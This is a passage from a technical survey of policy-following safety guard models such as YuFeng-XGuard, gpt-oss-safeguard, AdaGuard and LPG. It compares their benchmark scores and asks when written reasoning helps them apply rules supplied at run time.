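Alibaba's researchers gave YuFeng-XGuard that kind of practice. They had a teacher model take a labelled message and write a rule that added a category, or widened or narrowed an existing one, to either preserve or reverse the original verdict. To reverse the verdict on a harmless message, the teacher might write a rule that bans that kind of content. The teacher then judged the message again under the new rules, and a stronger model discarded examples whose verdicts didn't follow from the rules. The guard could no longer rely on the content alone, because the correct verdict depended on the rules in the input.

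*YuFeng-XGuard* reports two tests of this ability, one that adds rules for an online shop and one that widens or narrows existing categories. The Qwen3 models are general language models that can answer with or without thinking, whereas YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict first. All scores are in percent.

| Model | Added rules: recall | Precision | F1 | Changed categories: recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
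| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 32 | 99 | 49 | 4 | 50 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 86 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 56 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 72 | 92 | 81 | 95 | 50 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 91 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 64 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 64 | 99 | 77 | 95 | 52 | 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 84 | 99 | 91 | 89 | 65 | 75 |

Qwen3-8B caught a third of the violations of the added rules without thinking and 86% with thinking, and its F1 rose from 49% to 92%. This gain is much larger than any from reasoning on fixed taxonomies. However, YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 91% without writing any reasoning before its verdict, so training had given it most of what Qwen3-8B gained by thinking.

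Changed categories were harder for every model. The best, Qwen3-32B with thinking, reached only 77%, and about a third of its flags were wrong. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 67%, the same as a guard that flags everything would score if half the items in this test break the rules. Many of the errors were false alarms, perhaps because models kept applying the usual meaning of a category after a rule had narrowed it. For example, one rule limits the "medicine" category to text that encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. A guard following this rule should allow ordinary medical advice, which the default category covers.

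Alibaba's researchers built both tests and trained YuFeng-XGuard on the same types of rule change. Its high scores therefore show that a guard can learn to apply changed rules directly, but they don't show how well it would handle policies that operators write in other ways.

A guard can also bring in considerations outside the supplied policy. In one published example, a shop's policy bans hunting tools, among many other goods, and a user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. YuFeng-XGuard flags the request with 67% confidence, on the grounds that such traps might break wildlife laws in many jurisdictions. The more relevant question would have been whether the trap counts as a hunting tool under the shop's rule. *YuFeng-XGuard* acknowledges that the guard may misread ambiguous or contradictory rules.

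### Whether a guard follows the supplied rules

A correct verdict doesn't prove that a guard used the policy, because many violations would look harmful under any rules. *LPG* describes a more direct test. For each unsafe example, the researchers removed only the rules it broke, which changed the correct verdict to "safe".

Qwen3-4B made this change in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with thinking. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically for user-defined policies, made it in only 36%. Without thinking, Qwen3-4B may have an advantage here because it seldom flags anything. It is fairer to compare DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B with thinking, since their F1 scores with the full policy were similar, at 56.6% and 55.1% respectively.

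The researchers also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time without thinking and 89.1% with it. Thinking made Qwen3-4B more responsive to the rules' content and less sensitive to their order. DynaGuard-8B's results suggest that a guard trained on policies can still rely on shortcuts if the training examples don't require it to read the policies.

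A guard that writes out its reasoning can still do poorly on rules supplied at run time if it learned to reason only about fixed categories. On GuardSet-X, in which each item has one rule, GuardReasoner-8B had an F1 of 22.5%, compared with 71.9% for Qwen3-4B without thinking. GuardReasoner was not designed for run-time policies, so this result doesn't mean it does its own task badly, but it shows that reasoning learned on one set of rules may not transfer to others.

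### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges content by a policy supplied at run time rather than a built-in taxonomy. The operator writes the policy in ordinary language and submits it with the content. The model reasons about both before giving a verdict. It comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and operators can set how much it reasons.

*AdaGuard* found that more reasoning did not improve its model's verdicts on policies for 20 kinds of input held out from training. The table gives F1 for the 20-billion-parameter version, with tokens and time averaged over these policies and five standard safety benchmarks.

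| Reasoning effort | F1 on run-time policies (%) | Output tokens | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.7 | 199 | 8.1 |
| Medium | 86.6 | 570 | 22.1 |
| High | 77.7 | 1,600 | 63.0 |

Medium effort took nearly three times as long as low effort for no gain, and high effort lowered F1 by nine points. The model's average on the standard benchmarks also fell by about eight points at high effort, so the problem isn't specific to run-time policies. Some of the loss could come from answers that ran too long or broke the required format.

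gpt-oss-safeguard also scored lower than guards trained for the task. YuFeng-XGuard beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20B by 14 points on added rules and 8 on changed categories, and AdaGuard beat it by 1.5 points on the held-out policies with a much smaller model. Each test came from the developers of the guard that won it. gpt-oss-safeguard still has the advantage that an operator can use it without collecting labels or training anything.

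### Rules that depend on one another

Real policies often contain exceptions and conditions, which the tests described so far don't examine separately. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a benchmark around them, with 1,000 conversations and three policies of increasing difficulty for each:

- **Level 0** has about 16 rules per policy, each of which the guard can judge independently.
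- **Level 1** adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter, for about 29 rules in total.
- **Level 2** has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten with invented concepts so that the guard can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

In one conversation, a user wants to compile public social-media posts about a named person. A Level 0 rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. A Level 1 exception waives that rule when the user is under deadline pressure, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has approved it. The guard must decide whether the exception applies before it can judge whether the chatbot complied with the original rule.

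The guard must name every rule that the conversation violates, typically five to seven. The table shows the percentage of conversations for which each model got the whole set exactly right. The models either read the full policy or judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already selected.

| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
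| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, full policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, full policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the ten general models tested, on a measure that gives credit for near matches. Under exact matching, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's exact-match scores with the full policy would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule at Levels 0 and 1 and 94% at Level 2. Much of the drop in its score from Level 0 to Level 1 could therefore come from having more rules to judge. Wrong labels may also lower scores, since other language models wrote and labelled the policies. Human experts who reviewed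 samples agreed with the labels just over 90% of the time.

The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard raised its Level 1 score from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. It could apply many of the rules individually but couldn't find and combine them in a long policy, even though it reasons before it answers. An operator could get around this by splitting up the policy, but would then have to run the guard once for every rule.

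Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, on the measure that credits near matches. The extra reasoning made little difference at Level 0 but added 5.5 points at Level 1 and 14.5 at Level 2. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in several steps, had a similar effect, raising its score by 1.3 points at Level 0, 9.4 at Level 1 and 7.2 at Level 2. These results are the clearest signs that reasoning at run time helps when rules interact or introduce unfamiliar concepts. However, both comparisons used general models without guard training, and neither turned reasoning off entirely.

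More reasoning doesn't remove all errors. At Level 0, models often matched a word in the conversation to a rule without checking who had said it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had only reported, or even denied. At Level 1, a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, despite other evidence that the exception didn't apply.

### Learning when to reason

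If reasoning helps mainly on hard rules, a guard could save time by answering the easy ones directly. AdaGuard, which Capital One built from a small Gemma model, labels how difficult each rule is to apply to a given message. It writes reasoning if the label is "high" and otherwise gives only a verdict.

AdaGuard first goes through SFT on examples with and without reasoning. It then learns when reasoning is worthwhile through GRPO. Whenever the guard reasons about a rule, the researchers also sample a verdict without reasoning and compare both with the correct one. The basic reward for correctness depends on the two results:

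| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 on hard items, +0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

The reward compares the guard's verdicts with and without reasoning. It is highest when reasoning corrects a mistake and lowest when reasoning introduces one. A separate reward discourages the guard from skipping reasoning on hard items. Without the comparison, the guard soon learned to reason about nearly every rule.

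On the held-out policies, AdaGuard's F1 was 86.6% without reasoning, 88.2% with reasoning for every rule, and 88.2% when it chose when to reason. Across all the tests, letting it choose reduced the average output from 1,069 tokens to 669 and the time per item from 11.6 seconds to 7.5, compared with reasoning for every rule. That is still nearly three times the 2.6 seconds for direct answers, for a gain of 1.6 points on the held-out policies.

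Reasoning helped more than that small average on hard items, which the researchers identified by how much three other models disagreed about the verdict. In earlier stages of AdaGuard's training, reasoning added seven to nine points of F1 on these items and made little difference on easy ones. Near the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict on about 23% of the rules that AdaGuard chose to reason about, but made a correct one wrong on about 17%, which cancelled out most of the benefit. The held-out policies also came from the same synthetic process as the training data, so policies from real operators might be harder.

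*SingGuard* (2026) describes another approach, in which Ant Group's guard for text and images gives a provisional verdict and stops if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it checks the message against each rule in turn and then gives a final answer. The researchers found that after SFT, the reasoning could simply justify the provisional verdict. During reinforcement learning, they therefore rewarded the final answer and excluded the first token from the update, so that the reasoning could more easily overturn the provisional verdict.

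With full reasoning, SingGuard was 74.2% accurate on changing rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. The difference reflects both training and reasoning, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. A confidence threshold can also fail when a policy contradicts the guard's usual classifications. If SingGuard classified every slur as unsafe with high confidence, it would stop before checking whether the game's policy allowed one.

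### Whether the reasoning can be trained in

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) replaces the written reasoning with ten latent steps. Four represent what the user wants, and six represent which rules apply. The guard then outputs a verdict and the numbers of any violated rules. It learns from a teacher's written analyses. Its training examples almost never repeat the same list of rules, which prevents it from learning to associate a verdict with a rule's position.

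*LPG* compares three ways of reaching a verdict after training on the same data. It tests them on a version of DynaBench, a set of long policies averaging about 14 rules, with some rule lists shuffled and some violated rules removed.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 68.1 |
| Ten latent steps | 72.2 |
| Written reasoning | 73.1 |

Written reasoning added five points over a direct verdict, and the ten latent steps recovered about four of them in roughly a fifth of the time. With more latent steps, the guard reached 73.5%, slightly above written reasoning. Extra computation therefore seems to help with run-time policies, but the guard doesn't have to produce it as text. The direct verdict's lower score suggests that the extra computation was still needed after training.

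These results come from policies similar to those in LPG's training data. Even on these policies, LPG misses many violations, with an F1 of 58.8%. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests policies for web agents and was not used in LPG's training, it scored 77.9%, less than a point above DynaGuard, a smaller model that gives its verdict directly.

A guard that has trained on changing rules has little reason to write out its reasoning for simple rules that an operator adds to a policy. YuFeng-XGuard's direct verdicts came within a point of Qwen3-8B's with thinking. When rules contradict a guard's training, as in CoSA, writing out the reasoning helped more than training on reasoning traces did, although that evidence comes mainly from one model and a small test. An operator with such rules has reason to use a guard that writes out its reasoning until one that answers directly has matched it on the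 operator's own policies.

Policies with interacting rules remain the strongest case for reasoning at run time. GPT-5.5 improved on these policies with more reasoning. DynaGuard-8B identified the full set of violations in 6.5% of Level 0 cases and almost none at the higher levels, even when it judged one rule at a time. But Zhang and colleagues did not test YuFeng-XGuard, AdaGuard or LPG. Running those guards on SafePyramid, with and without their reasoning, would show whether training can also teach a guard to resolve exceptions and conditions.
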